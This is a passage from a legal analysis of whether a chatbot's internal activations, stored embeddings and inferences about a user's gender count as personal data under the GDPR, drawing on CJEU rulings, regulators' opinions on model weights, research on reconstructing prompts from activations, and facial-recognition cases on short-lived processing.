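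Wachter and Mittelstadt divide the process in *YS* into the analysis, the conclusion about the applicant and the decision that follows. They read the Court as excluding the analysis, and any inferences made during it, from personal data without addressing the conclusion or the decision. They find it inconceivable that a final assessment or decision would not be personal data.

Wachter and Mittelstadt also discuss the opinion of the Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser, who made a similar distinction in *YS*. She accepted that a person's weight could be expressed in kilos or by a word such as "obese", but she did not regard the reasoning that leads to "obese" as facts about the person. They doubt that this distinction can be maintained, because it is hard to reason about someone without making further inferences along the way. They also worry that it would protect only verifiable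 conclusions.

In their view, *Nowak* widened the definition to include opinions and assessments but gave people little power over them, leaving inferences as "economy class" personal data. Wachter puts the conflict more starkly in *Data protection in the age of Big Data*, writing that *YS* (2014) clearly excludes inferences and *Nowak* (2017) includes them. This reading of *YS* is broader than the judgment requires, because the Court was considering the application of law to facts. It did not consider a guess at a fact missing from the file, such as an applicant's undisclosed religion.

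A later ruling more directly supports treating inferences as personal data. In case C-579/21 (2023), the CJEU treated personal data as including information "resulting from a processing of personal data", according to slides by the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025). On that wording, an advertising platform's entry "female, 80%" is very likely personal data. An intermediate value inside a calculation is less clearly a result in the same sense.

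### Opinions belong to their authors

*SRB* added a simpler test for opinions. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. A lower court ruled that the data protection supervisor should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before treating them as personal data.

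The CJEU disagreed. A personal opinion expresses someone's thinking and is therefore necessarily linked to that person, so the supervisor did not need to examine the comments further. The Court also noted that "or" joins the three criteria, so content alone can be enough. *Rethinking Personal Data* (Burton, 2025) concludes that companies should treat opinions as personal data by default.

This shortcut helps Anna with her own message, which contains her views about her career, but not with the inference "female", because she did not express that view and the model that produced it is not a natural person. For the inference, she would have to rely on *Nowak* and argue that, like the candidate in that case, she has been assessed by someone else.

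### Applying the test to Anna

The content of "Anna is female" is plainly about Anna, but the chatbot's activations might not mean that. They might instead represent the fact that most people who do ballet are women, which is information about ballet, just as a valuation is information about a house. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's checks suggest that their probes detected the user's own attributes, but a court would need similar evidence about the chatbot that Anna used.

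A less certain guess also contains less information about the person. If the probe in the toy example had given "female" a probability of 50% instead of 80%, and half of the service's users were women, the activations would have revealed nothing about Anna's gender that the operator could not have assumed about any user. The Working Party did not require information to be proven, but there must be some information.

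Purpose is harder for Anna to establish. The examiner in *Nowak* wrote comments to record an evaluation, whereas the chatbot's operator wanted to answer a question and may not have known that the model represented gender. Anna could reply that the operator ran the whole calculation to give her advice suited to her, and that this amounts to treating her in a certain way. But on that argument, every activation behind a personalised answer would relate to the user by purpose, whatever it represented.

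A stored user embedding meets the purpose criterion much more easily. YouTube uses its embeddings to decide which videos to show each viewer, so an embedding would relate to the viewer even if no probe could find gender in it. This does not settle whether "female" is a separate item of information within the embedding, which matters if the viewer wants to know what the company has inferred.

To meet the effect criterion, Anna must show that the representation is likely to have an impact on her rights or interests. Failing an exam kept Nowak from qualifying, whereas Anna can ignore a suggestion to become a nurse. Her case would be stronger if an employer used the same model to screen job applications. She would also need to show that the gender representation influenced the advice. The available experiments provide the best evidence of such influence for film recommendations, which barely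 affect anyone's rights, and much weaker evidence for advice about pay or careers.

### The argument for coverage

On the Working Party's reading, a guess that someone is female can be personal data even if it is wrong and nobody has put it into words. The Working Party reasoned that format does not matter because the directive covered automatic processing. If numbers in a computer's memory can be personal data, arranging them in an unusual way should make no difference. A machine may act on information that no human ever sees, and steering can show that a model's later layers respond to what its earlier layers encoded.

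Excluding unstated inferences would also give companies a reason not to write inferences down. A company that writes "female" in a profile and uses it to choose job advertisements has to comply with the GDPR for that entry. Under an exclusion, it could avoid those duties by having a neural network make the same distinction internally. The CJEU was concerned about a similar gap in *Nowak*, where refusing to classify the exam script as personal data would have removed it from data protection supervision altogether.

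*YS* is less of an obstacle than it first appears. The Court excluded the legal analysis partly because the applicant could not check its accuracy. "Female" resembles that analysis, since it is an intermediate step between Anna's message and the advice, but Anna can easily check whether it is correct. The Court also classified gender as personal data, even where it appeared within the analysis. However, the applicants' genders were already in the file, whereas a model may have inferred Anna's, so her lawyers would have to extend the ruling by analogy.

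### The argument against

The Article 29 Working Party's opinion also contains an example that favours the operator. A blood sample is a source of personal data, but the Working Party did not regard the sample itself as biometric data, meaning data about a person's measurable physical traits. The law on personal data applies once someone extracts information from the sample. If activations are like the blood and a probe is like the laboratory test, an auditor who trains a probe and applies it to Anna's activations creates the information that she is female, and the operator never had it.

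The comparison with binary code is also open to challenge, because nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in Anna's activations. Programmers agreed in advance which patterns of ones and zeros stand for which letters, so anyone who knows the convention can read a stored name. To read Anna's activations, a researcher has to choose categories and fit a probe.

These points are persuasive when a probe can read an attribute that the model does not use, but weaker when steering shows that the attribute changed the answer. A hospital that leaves a blood sample untested does not treat the patient differently because of what is in it. But if an automatic device analysed the blood and adjusted the patient's medicine without displaying a result, it would be odd to say that nobody had extracted any information. A model that gives Anna different advice because it represents her as female is closer to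 that device. Evidence that the model used the attribute would therefore help to show that the activations contained information, as well as that the information had an effect.

A broader objection concerns the law's reach. *The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argues that the CJEU's case law and the Working Party's guidance make it plausible that everything will soon be, or contain, personal data. As technology gets better at analysing people and responding to them, any information is likely to relate to someone in purpose or effect.

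Language models compute thousands of numbers for every token. If everything that someone could decode from these numbers counted as personal data, Anna's data might include her likely height, favourite season and taste in furniture, depending on which probes people thought of building. The operator could never list all the information it held about her.

The Working Party shared some of this concern and warned against stretching data protection rules to situations legislators had not designed them for. But it preferred to keep the definition wide and use the flexibility in the other rules to avoid absurd results. *Nowak* takes the same approach, although *YS* shows that the Court has sometimes narrowed the definition instead. An operator that argued only that compliance is burdensome would therefore have a difficult case.

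A court could also limit coverage without excluding activations altogether. It could consider what a pattern of activations represents, as it would consider a whole photograph rather than each pixel, and require evidence that the pattern describes the user and affects how the system treats them. Most activations would then fall outside the definition of personal data. But an operator might not know whether it held personal data until someone tested for such patterns, and a company that preferred not to know could avoid testing.

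### The prompt is already personal data

One reply to the "law of everything" objection is that the GDPR already applies to Anna's message, so classifying the inference as personal data would bring no new company under the law in her case. It would only extend the operator's duties to the inference.

This makes coverage look less drastic, but it also lets the operator argue that coverage is unnecessary. If the chatbot treats women unfairly, Anna could complain that the operator processed her message unfairly, without proving that any part of the activations was personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves consider the status of inferences less important than whether people have any control over how others see them. They argue that data protection law focuses on the information that goes into an analysis and protects people much less from what comes out, so they propose a new right to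 reasonable inferences.

Whether an inference is personal data still matters when the inference is wrong, as with the woman whom a model represents as a man because she writes about Linux. The GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to that inference only if it is personal data. Even then, she might not be able to have it corrected, because the scope of the right to correction depends on the data's purpose. Under *Nowak*, for example, candidates cannot use that right to correct their wrong answers after an exam. Whether an inference is personal data may also determine whether a guess about race receives the stronger protection for sensitive data.

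Whether an embedding is personal data in its own right matters most when it is kept or shared without the text it was computed from. An operator might delete Anna's messages but keep their embedding attached to her account, or send the embedding to another company that never sees the messages. Anna could then no longer rely on the messages' status as personal data. If the embedding were not also personal data, the operator could keep using what it had learned from the messages, and her rights over them would no longer help her.

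## Is the person identifiable, and do views on model weights carry over?

A company that receives Anna's embedding without her name may be able to work out that it describes a woman who does ballet, but not which woman. Article 4(1) covers information only if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. The embedding could therefore be personal data for the chatbot's operator but not for the recipient.

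Under Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the controller or by anyone else. According to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025), the factors to consider include the cost, time and resources needed for identification, current technology and possible advances. Data that nobody could realistically trace to a person a few years ago may therefore be personal data now.

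### Who must be able to identify the person?

The leading case is *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected that federal institutions' websites kept visitors' IP addresses, the numbers devices use to send and receive data online. His internet provider gave him a new address each time he connected. The institutions couldn't identify him from an address, but the provider could.

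The CJEU held that no single party needs to have all the information that identifies someone. After a cyberattack, for example, the institutions might be able to go to the authorities, who could obtain the customer's name from the provider. If German law offered such a route, the IP addresses were personal data for the institutions as well. The Court added that a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

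*IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) concerned a string of characters that looks meaningless to a human reader. IAB Europe, an association of online advertising companies, had designed the string to record whether a website's visitors had accepted or refused particular uses of their data. It argued that it could not identify anyone from a string and had no direct access to its members' data. The CJEU held that the string was personal data if someone could reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. Although IAB Europe needed its members' help to identify anyone, the string could still be personal data because the association's rules obliged members to give it identifying information on request.

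The CJEU developed the idea further in *SRB*, a 2025 case about comments that a banking agency sent to Deloitte with codes in place of names. The comments remained personal data for the agency because it could still match the codes to people. For Deloitte, they were personal data only if it could undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way, for instance by cross-checking the comments against other information. But Deloitte's inability to identify people would not excuse the agency from telling them who would receive their data. For that duty, the Court looked at whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

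Passing data on can also make them personal data. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that a number is personal data for a repairer or parts dealer who can reasonably link it to the vehicle's owner. The court held that it is then also personal data, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer could not identify the owner itself.

No court has applied these rulings to a user embedding. If Anna's operator stored one, they would suggest the following:

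| Holder of the embedding | What else the holder has | Is Anna identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's operator | Her account and messages | Yes |
| An advertising partner that receives it with a code | Its own records of customers and devices | Probably, if it can match the code to one of them |
| A consultancy that receives it with a code | No list of users and no right to ask for one | Perhaps not, unless the numbers themselves give her away |

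### Signed-in users, anonymous users and other people

A signed-in user is almost certainly identifiable. The operator has Anna's account details, and its software must track which activations belong to her request. Chatbot servers often process several users' requests at once, and without that link Anna might receive someone else's advice. The activations are therefore connected to her account for as long as they exist. Signing up under a nickname would make little difference if the operator also had her email address or payment details.

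Someone who uses the chatbot without an account may still be identifiable through an IP address, as Breyer was, if the operator keeps the address and can legally obtain the internet subscriber's name. The conversation itself may also identify the person. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) cite a study by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which used language models to identify the people behind pseudonymous profiles and conversations. When 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the best method identified up to 68% of the people, while conventional methods identified almost none.

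An operator could make identification much harder by discarding IP addresses, storing no conversations and assigning no persistent identifiers. If a visitor to such a service revealed nothing distinctive, the activations might represent "female" without relating to anyone identifiable. However, Recital 26 mentions "singling out" as a means of identification, which matters if the operator uses a cookie to recognise returning visitors. The operator may not know a visitor's name, but it can link stored information to her and treat her differently from everyone else, so it would struggle to argue that its visitors are anonymous.

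Prompts also contain information about people who have never used the service. Suppose Anna asks whether her colleague Tomás Ferreira, a physiotherapist in Lyon, should apply for a promotion. The model might represent him as Portuguese because of his name. A web search for his name, job and city would probably find him, so he is identifiable even though the operator has no account for him. If Anna mentions only "my brother", it is less certain that he is identifiable, because the operator would have to start from Anna's identity and investigate her family. If she mentions "a nurse I met on a train", probably nobody could identify the nurse by reasonable means.

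There is less evidence of what models encode about people like Ferreira. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti designed their probes to pick out the user's attributes and ignore those of other people in the text. A claim on his behalf would need probes trained to pick out those other people's attributes and ignore the user's.

### Recovering the prompt from the activations

A company that receives activations without a name may be able to recover the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the standard type of language model is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

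They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from the model's weights and the vectors for all the tokens at one layer. It starts with the first token, running candidates from the vocabulary through the model until one produces the right vector. It then keeps that token and searches for the next one in the same way. This works because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. For a message of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SipIt needs at most a million trials, while a search through whole messages would have to consider about 10^94 possibilities.

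Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested other methods, some of which do not require direct access to the attacked model's weights. They recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation from the activations in a middle layer of Llama 3, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. A reconstruction of that quality may contain mistakes and still reveal a patient's name or an unusual combination of symptoms.

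Removing Anna's account number from her activations is therefore not enough to make them anonymous. If her message began "I'm Anna" and named her employer, a recipient with the right weights could recover both. This is a realistic means of identification for open models, because anyone can download their weights. The question in *SRB* was whether Deloitte could identify people in another way, and prompt reconstruction may be such a way for activations.

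SipIt needs the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models, and a vector for every token. A recipient of a single vector, such as the advertising embedding in *PALATE*, would have much less information to work from. Rounding the numbers or adding noise can also make an exact match harder to find. The proof concerns text models, not every way of condensing a history, so it does not show that YouTube's 1,152 numbers can be turned back into a list of thousands of videos.

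Reconstruction also recovers the text Anna typed, not the inference "female". It shows that the activations can identify her, but not that they contain a guess about her gender. However, a recipient who has recovered her name can apply a gender probe to the same vectors and link the result to her.

### The dispute over weights

Regulators have so far argued mainly about weights. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, takes the view most favourable to AI companies, that a language model contains no personal data. On this view, a company that merely stores a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand access to the weights or have them corrected.

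A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the Commissioner argues that none of them refers to anyone. Training adjusts the weights so that "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would complete *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The Commissioner sees this as a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. On this view, the weights lack the "targeted association" with a particular person or their property that the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers had in the CJEU's cases.

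Researchers have nonetheless made models reproduce names and contact details from their training data. The Hamburg Commissioner replied that a model can produce a plausible detail by chance, so checking whether it memorised the detail requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The Commissioner also argued that the attacks take expertise and money, and that some may be illegal in Germany, so under *Breyer* they may not count as means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

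The EDPB took a stricter position in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's authority had requested, it concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Authorities have to assess this case by case, considering the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

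Nolte and colleagues at the University of Tübingen went further and argued that some models are themselves personal data. Downloading or sharing such a model would then be processing. They pointed out that a JPEG file can be personal data even though nobody can see the photograph by looking at the file's bytes. Estimates of how much training text language models memorise word for word range from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are personal data, a stronger conclusion than the opinion's case-by-case test requires.

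The factual basis for the Hamburg position has weakened since 2024. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) cites an expert report in which extracting personal information such as email signatures cost about $200 in computing, which is hard to call disproportionate. The verification argument is also weaker when the person concerned does the checking, because people can recognise their own email signature without seeing the training data. But a successful extraction from one model doesn't show that every model contains personal data, and the CJEU has not ruled on the question.

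### Why activations are different

The regulators were considering what a trained model retains about people in its training data, whereas Anna's case concerns numbers that a model computed from her own message. An operator might still cite the Hamburg paper in its defence.

**Training blends many people's data together.** The Hamburg Commissioner described weights as general patterns that no longer contain references to individuals, and noted that Denmark's authority had compared a model to a statistical report. A report on thousands of people barely changes if one of them gives a different answer, but Anna's activations come from her message alone, so they change as soon as she replaces "ballet" with "boxing".

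Activations belong to a particular conversation, and the operator's software connects that conversation to an account. In this respect they are closer to Nowak's exam script, which the institute kept under a candidate number, than to a fragment of a surname. The objection that no one can be identified from the numbers may hold for a weight that links "Mü" to "ller" for every user.

The Commissioner distinguished model weights from encrypted data because no key can recover all the training data from a model. Encryption pairs each text with exactly one coded version, so the right key recovers the text in full. For activations, the research on reconstruction points the other way, with the weights serving as something like the key. Nikolaou and colleagues contrast their findings with the Hamburg paper, arguing that even if training examples are difficult to recover from weights, a user's input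 remains recoverable from the activations.

The argument that personal data takes too much effort to extract from model weights doesn't carry over to Anna's activations. An outsider who wants to find a memorised address has to attack the model and then check the result, but Anna's operator already has her message and account, so it knows whose activations they are. Reading "female" from them still requires training a probe, but *Breyer* concerned the effort of identifying a person, not of interpreting information about someone already identified.

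The operator could argue that the risk of a stranger breaking into its servers to copy activations should not count towards identifiability, because breaking in is illegal. That argument doesn't apply to the operator's access to its own system.

Some of the Hamburg reasoning carries over, because the general association between ballet and women comes from the weights. In the toy example, the probe's direction (0.8, −0.6, 0.4) describes how the model represents gender and contains no information about Anna, but her score of 1.4 along that direction depends on her message. A court could accept everything the Commissioner wrote about weights and still treat the score, or the activations used to compute it, as relating to her.

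The claim that numbers inside a model are too abstract to be personal data also still supports a narrower argument, that there is no information about Anna's gender until someone builds a probe. It no longer shows that she is unidentifiable.

Nolte and colleagues' evidence about memorisation doesn't help Anna answer that argument. It concerns facts in the training data, such as the surname of the American president, which GPT-J, an older open model, could supply when asked. Anna's gender was never in the training data. If she wins, it will be because the model computed something from her message, which would be true even if it had memorised no facts about anyone.

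The Hamburg Commissioner did not exclude activations from the GDPR. The Commissioner's paper covers only what a model stores, and in it the Commissioner accepts that a system using the model must comply with the GDPR when it processes personal data. The paper lists inputs and outputs as things to which people's rights can apply, and does not discuss numbers computed during use. A chatbot could hardly turn a personal input into a personal output without handling personal data on the way, although an operator may read the paper as leaving out everything between the two.

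The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has come closer to addressing that middle stage. Its data protection committee is preparing guidelines on how Convention 108+, its modernised data protection treaty, applies to language models. The draft of 12 May 2026 discusses personal data "embedded in model parameters" but does not mention activations. It warns that inferences can significantly affect people "even where direct identification is absent", and it applies the principle of accuracy to inferential processing as well as to datasets and outputs.

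A revised draft of 26 August is more explicit. According to PPC Land, it states that personal data can be processed in "intermediate operations or connected components" even when a system's input and output contain none. It also says organisations should be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of a system's memory, including caches and vector stores (databases of embeddings). This would apply more naturally to a stored embedding than to activations that are discarded when the request ends.

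The wording about intermediate operations fits Anna's case well, although it could equally refer to a search the system runs before answering. It also does not specify which intermediate numbers are personal data. The guidelines would not create new obligations and would interpret a treaty other than the GDPR, so a court in an EU country could treat them as persuasive at most. The committee planned to consider them at its plenary meeting in November 2026.

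### The attempt to change the definition

While regulators were debating model weights, the European Commission tried to change the GDPR's definition of personal data through its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. Under the proposed Article 4(1), information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it have become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

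Like *SRB*, the proposal judged data from the position of whoever holds them. It would have made little difference to Anna's claim against the chatbot's operator, which knows who she is, but it would have mattered more for companies that receive her data later. Suppose a consultancy receives her embedding under a code and passes it to an advertiser that can match the code to her phone. Under the ruling on vehicle numbers, the embedding may be personal data for the consultancy too, because it is supplying someone who can identify her. The advertiser's ability to identify her would not by itself have made the embedding personal data for the consultancy under the Commission's wording.

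The EDPB opposed the amendment in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU's institutions. White reported that they were concerned about its effect on pseudonymised data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Under the amendment, a company might have avoided the GDPR by having another company keep the list of names.

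Member states had opposed the change since February 2026, and the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, nevertheless described the definition as only superficially unchanged, because the governments also want new rules on pseudonymisation that would make it easier to train AI. The EDPB would advise on how to apply pseudonymisation techniques consistently. The new rules could affect the status of coded embeddings even if Article 4(1) stays the same, depending on what counts as adequate protection against identification.

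Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. Germany's reported objections included the lack of an impact assessment and the rules on cookie banners, so the three votes do not necessarily show support for a narrower definition of personal data. The reform also contains separate exceptions for AI training, which have been controversial too.

The European Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate with the governments and the Commission. Its political camps were still far apart at the beginning of October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament still had no position on 25 October, when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported the governments' agreement. Rudl expected Parliament to reach a position in February 2027. The Commission's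 wording could in theory return during the negotiations, but only if Parliament supported it and the governments gave up a position they have held for most of a year.

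## Does a calculation that lasts milliseconds count as processing?

The GDPR applies only if someone processes personal data. Anna's operator might argue that a value has not been meaningfully processed if it exists for a few milliseconds and nobody sees it. In *GDPR bypass by design?*, George, Reutimann and Tamò-Larrieux (2019) asked more generally whether transient processing offers a way around the regulation.

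The wording of Article 4(2) gives the operator little basis for arguing that a calculation is too brief to count as processing. It sets no minimum duration and lists erasure as an example of processing, so a company that deletes data at once has still carried out at least one listed operation. The GDPR has no counterpart to Colorado's rule, which relaxes a consent requirement for some sensitive inferences deleted within 24 hours.

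The definition also covers operations whose input is personal data. Anna's message is personal data, so converting it into activations is an operation on personal data even if the activations are not. If the activations are also personal data, storing, reusing and deleting them are further operations on personal data.

### The app that kept nothing

The closest ruling on the GDPR itself is the Court of Justice's *RK v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2023). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Czech health ministry required venues to check customers' certificates with an app called čTečka. The app scanned a QR code and showed the customer's name, date of birth and whether the certificate was valid. Pressing a button also showed details such as the vaccine type and vaccination date. The app displayed this information only temporarily and did not store or send it.

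The Czech Supreme Administrative Court doubted that converting a code into readable text and displaying it was processing, because it saw no risk that anyone would misuse the data. It also suggested that the steps together might amount to processing even if none did alone.

The Court of Justice held that the check was processing. It reasoned that the words "any operation" in Article 4(2) showed that legislators intended a broad meaning. The app let the person at the door consult personal data and use them to assess whether the customer met the health rules. The Court also found support in the EU regulation on Covid certificates, which stated that the GDPR applied to such checks.

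An operator therefore can't avoid the GDPR merely by storing no data. But čTečka existed to show information to a person, whereas nobody looks at Anna's activations. The Court did not have to decide whether a calculation that displays nothing counts as processing. It probably does, because Article 4(2) covers operations "whether or not by automated means" and lists use separately from consultation. A chatbot uses Anna's message to produce an answer even if no employee reads the message.

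French tobacco shops have used cameras that make something closer to a demographic inference. AI software scanned customers' faces, estimated whether they were adults and showed a green or red light. According to *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the design was meant to comply with the GDPR by not storing, recording or transmitting the images. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, still assessed the cameras under the GDPR and found that they failed its requirements of necessity and proportionality, as PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* reported. The CNIL's position is not a court ruling, but it applies the GDPR to an age estimate that the system then discards.

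### Half a million faces

Courts have examined short-lived data most closely in cases about police surveillance. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two of these uses in Cardiff, one in a shopping street and the other outside a defence exhibition.

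The cameras filmed everyone who came within range. Software isolated each face, measured its features and turned them into a template, a set of numbers unique to that image. It compared the template with those of people on a watchlist, usually 400 to 800 people, and calculated a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two images.

| Data | How long the police kept them |
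|---|---|
| Face image without a match | Deleted immediately |
| Template of a passer-by's face | Deleted immediately, even after a match |
| Face image with a possible match | Up to 24 hours |
| Report of a match | 31 days |
| Ordinary camera footage | 31 days |

No officer could see the images or templates of people who did not match. The police argued that Bridges's right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights was not engaged, partly because the process was nearly instantaneous. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the High Court judges Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) disagreed, holding that capturing, storing and processing biometric data, "even momentarily", was enough to engage Article 8.

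On data protection, the police argued that they were processing personal data only about people on the watchlist, since they could not name anyone else. The judges held that the templates were also the passers-by's personal data, because they singled each person out. The police then argued that their purpose was to identify wanted people, not passers-by. The judges replied that the comparison could work only if each passer-by's template uniquely identified that person too. Making the template therefore counted as sensitive processing in its own right, even though it was an intermediate step and the template was deleted at once.

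Bridges still lost in the High Court, which considered the use of the system lawful. He won on appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), where the Court of Appeal held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found the police's data protection impact assessment deficient. His success did not depend on how long the police kept the data.

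The appeal judges called automatic, almost instantaneous deletion a "crucial" part of the system and said that the legal framework should require it. When weighing whether the interference was proportionate, they also agreed that the impact on each passer-by was negligible. Quick deletion helped the police justify what they did, but the law still applied to the data.

These judgments interpret British legislation and do not bind EU courts. But the legislation implemented EU directives with definitions close to the GDPR's, so the reasoning on personal data carries over fairly well. An Australian dispute over facial recognition in shops produced a similar division. The Administrative Review Tribunal held in 2026 that the retailer Bunnings had been allowed to use the technology (Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*). It left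 in place the finding that privacy safeguards apply even to systems that keep data for "mere milliseconds", according to Australia's privacy regulator (the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*).

Bridges also faced a problem of proof similar to Anna's. By the time he sued, the police had deleted the footage and couldn't check whether the system had ever scanned him. They conceded for practical reasons that it had, and the High Court said it would have accepted his presence near the cameras as sufficient proof anyway. But a facial recognition system makes a template of every face it scans, whereas a language model doesn't necessarily represent every user's gender, so although Anna can easily show that the model processed her message, that alone wouldn't prove it had represented her gender.

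### The German number plates

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered similar facts in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). Bavarian police covertly recorded the number plates of passing vehicles, along with the place, date, time and direction of travel, and compared the plates with police records. If there was no match, the system automatically deleted the data within seconds. A driver objected to these checks.

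The case concerned the right to informational self-determination under the German constitution, not the GDPR. The court asked whether the state had interfered with that right, which is a different question from whether a company has processed data within the meaning of Article 4(2).

The court held that the police interfered with the rights of every driver they checked, including those whose plates produced no match. This departed from its 2008 ruling. Recording the plate and comparing it with the records were two separate interferences. The quick deletion made them less serious, but they were still interferences because the police had deliberately checked every passing driver.

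The court also restated an exception under which there is generally no interference if the authorities capture data without targeting and solely for technical reasons, then delete them immediately, anonymously and without a trace, with no interest in knowing what they contain. The exception did not apply to the plates because the police needed to record all of them for the check to work.

### A by-product nobody asked for

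Anna's operator can best distinguish the precedents by arguing that it never set out to infer her sex. The police in Cardiff and Bavaria installed their systems to make a particular comparison, and the French shops bought cameras to estimate age. The operator wanted a chatbot that answers questions. If the model represents Anna as female, that is a by-product of its training, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about it.

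The provider could use the German exception to develop its argument. The provider did not target Anna's gender, had no interest in it and discarded the activations as soon as the answer was complete. But the exception also requires that the data leave no trace. If the representation of gender led the model to suggest nursing, the answer is a trace of that representation, and Anna can read the answer in her chat history. The exception fits better where a probe can find gender in the activations but changing that representation through steering does not change the answer.

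The High Court's reasoning about templates is also of limited help to Anna. Facial recognition cannot work without a template of each passer-by, but a chatbot can give career advice without representing gender. When Yan and colleagues removed demographic directions from their models' activations, the models still recommended films. A demographic representation may influence an answer without being needed to produce it.

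None of this takes the calculation outside Article 4(2). Thomas Helbing's *Processing (Article 4(2) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, describes processing as a purely objective concept that does not depend on the intent or knowledge of whoever handles the data. On that view, an operation is still processing even if the operator has no interest in gender, though that lack of interest may matter more when a court decides whether data are sensitive. The German court could consider the authorities' interest because it was deciding whether the state had interfered with a constitutional right. The wording of Article 4(2) contains no equivalent test.

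### What operators keep

Even in an ordinary chat, some of the numbers last much longer than milliseconds. In each layer, attention computes two further vectors for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take in information from them. The keys and values for Anna's message don't change as the answer grows, so the system keeps them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every new word. They remain in memory at least until the answer is complete.

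Operators can also keep the cache after that, often for minutes or hours, so the model can respond faster if Anna sends another message. The software then loads the old keys and values and calculates only the new ones. The model computes keys and values from the running vectors, so they may encode gender too. The probes discussed earlier did not read the keys and values, so an expert would have to test the cache separately.

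Some operators also record activations for debugging or research, save facts about users or store embeddings. These forms of storage preserve the inference to different degrees:

| What the operator keeps | How long it lasts | Does it contain the inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in use | Usually until the calculation is finished | Possibly |
| Key-value cache | Until the answer is complete, or for minutes or hours longer | Possibly |
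| Logged activations | As long as the operator keeps the log | Possibly, and an expert can test them later |
| Saved memory, such as "does ballet" | Often until the user or operator deletes it | No, but the model can make the inference again |
| User embedding | Until replaced, which at YouTube happens every 24 hours | Possibly |

The longer an operator stores the numbers, the stronger the case for treating them as processed data in their own right. A cache that lasts an hour involves storage and retrieval, both of which Article 4(2) lists as forms of processing. The operator can no longer claim to delete the numbers immediately, although it can still claim that it keeps them only for a technical reason, to answer faster, and not for what they represent.

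The technical excuse also does not apply to a user embedding, because the operator stores it to make predictions about the user. Each version is short-lived, but this hardly matters because a regular YouTube viewer nearly always has a current one. The technical excuse does not cover the intermediate numbers that Alipay caches and reuses either.

However, longer storage does not show that the numbers represent gender, because a cache or embedding that an operator keeps for a year might contain nothing about it. Activations might represent gender clearly even if they last only a millisecond.

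Saved memories show why how long an inference lasts can be a poor measure of its effect. If the operator adds a stored "does ballet" to all of Anna's questions, the model may represent her as female each time she writes. Each inference disappears with its activations, but her next question can produce much the same one. Deleting activations promptly does little to protect her while the stored memory stays in her account.

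South Wales Police deleted the templates at once but kept the camera footage for 31 days, so someone with the right software could presumably have made new templates from it. The High Court still considered the templates separately from the footage. Likewise, an operator that stores Anna's messages can recompute her activations, but that does not mean the operator is already storing them.

### One operation or two?

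The chatbot's run on Anna's message is almost certainly processing, however short it is. It is much less certain that inferring "female" is a separate operation with its own purpose. Article 4(2) refers to "any operation or set of operations" but gives no rule for dividing a continuous calculation into parts.

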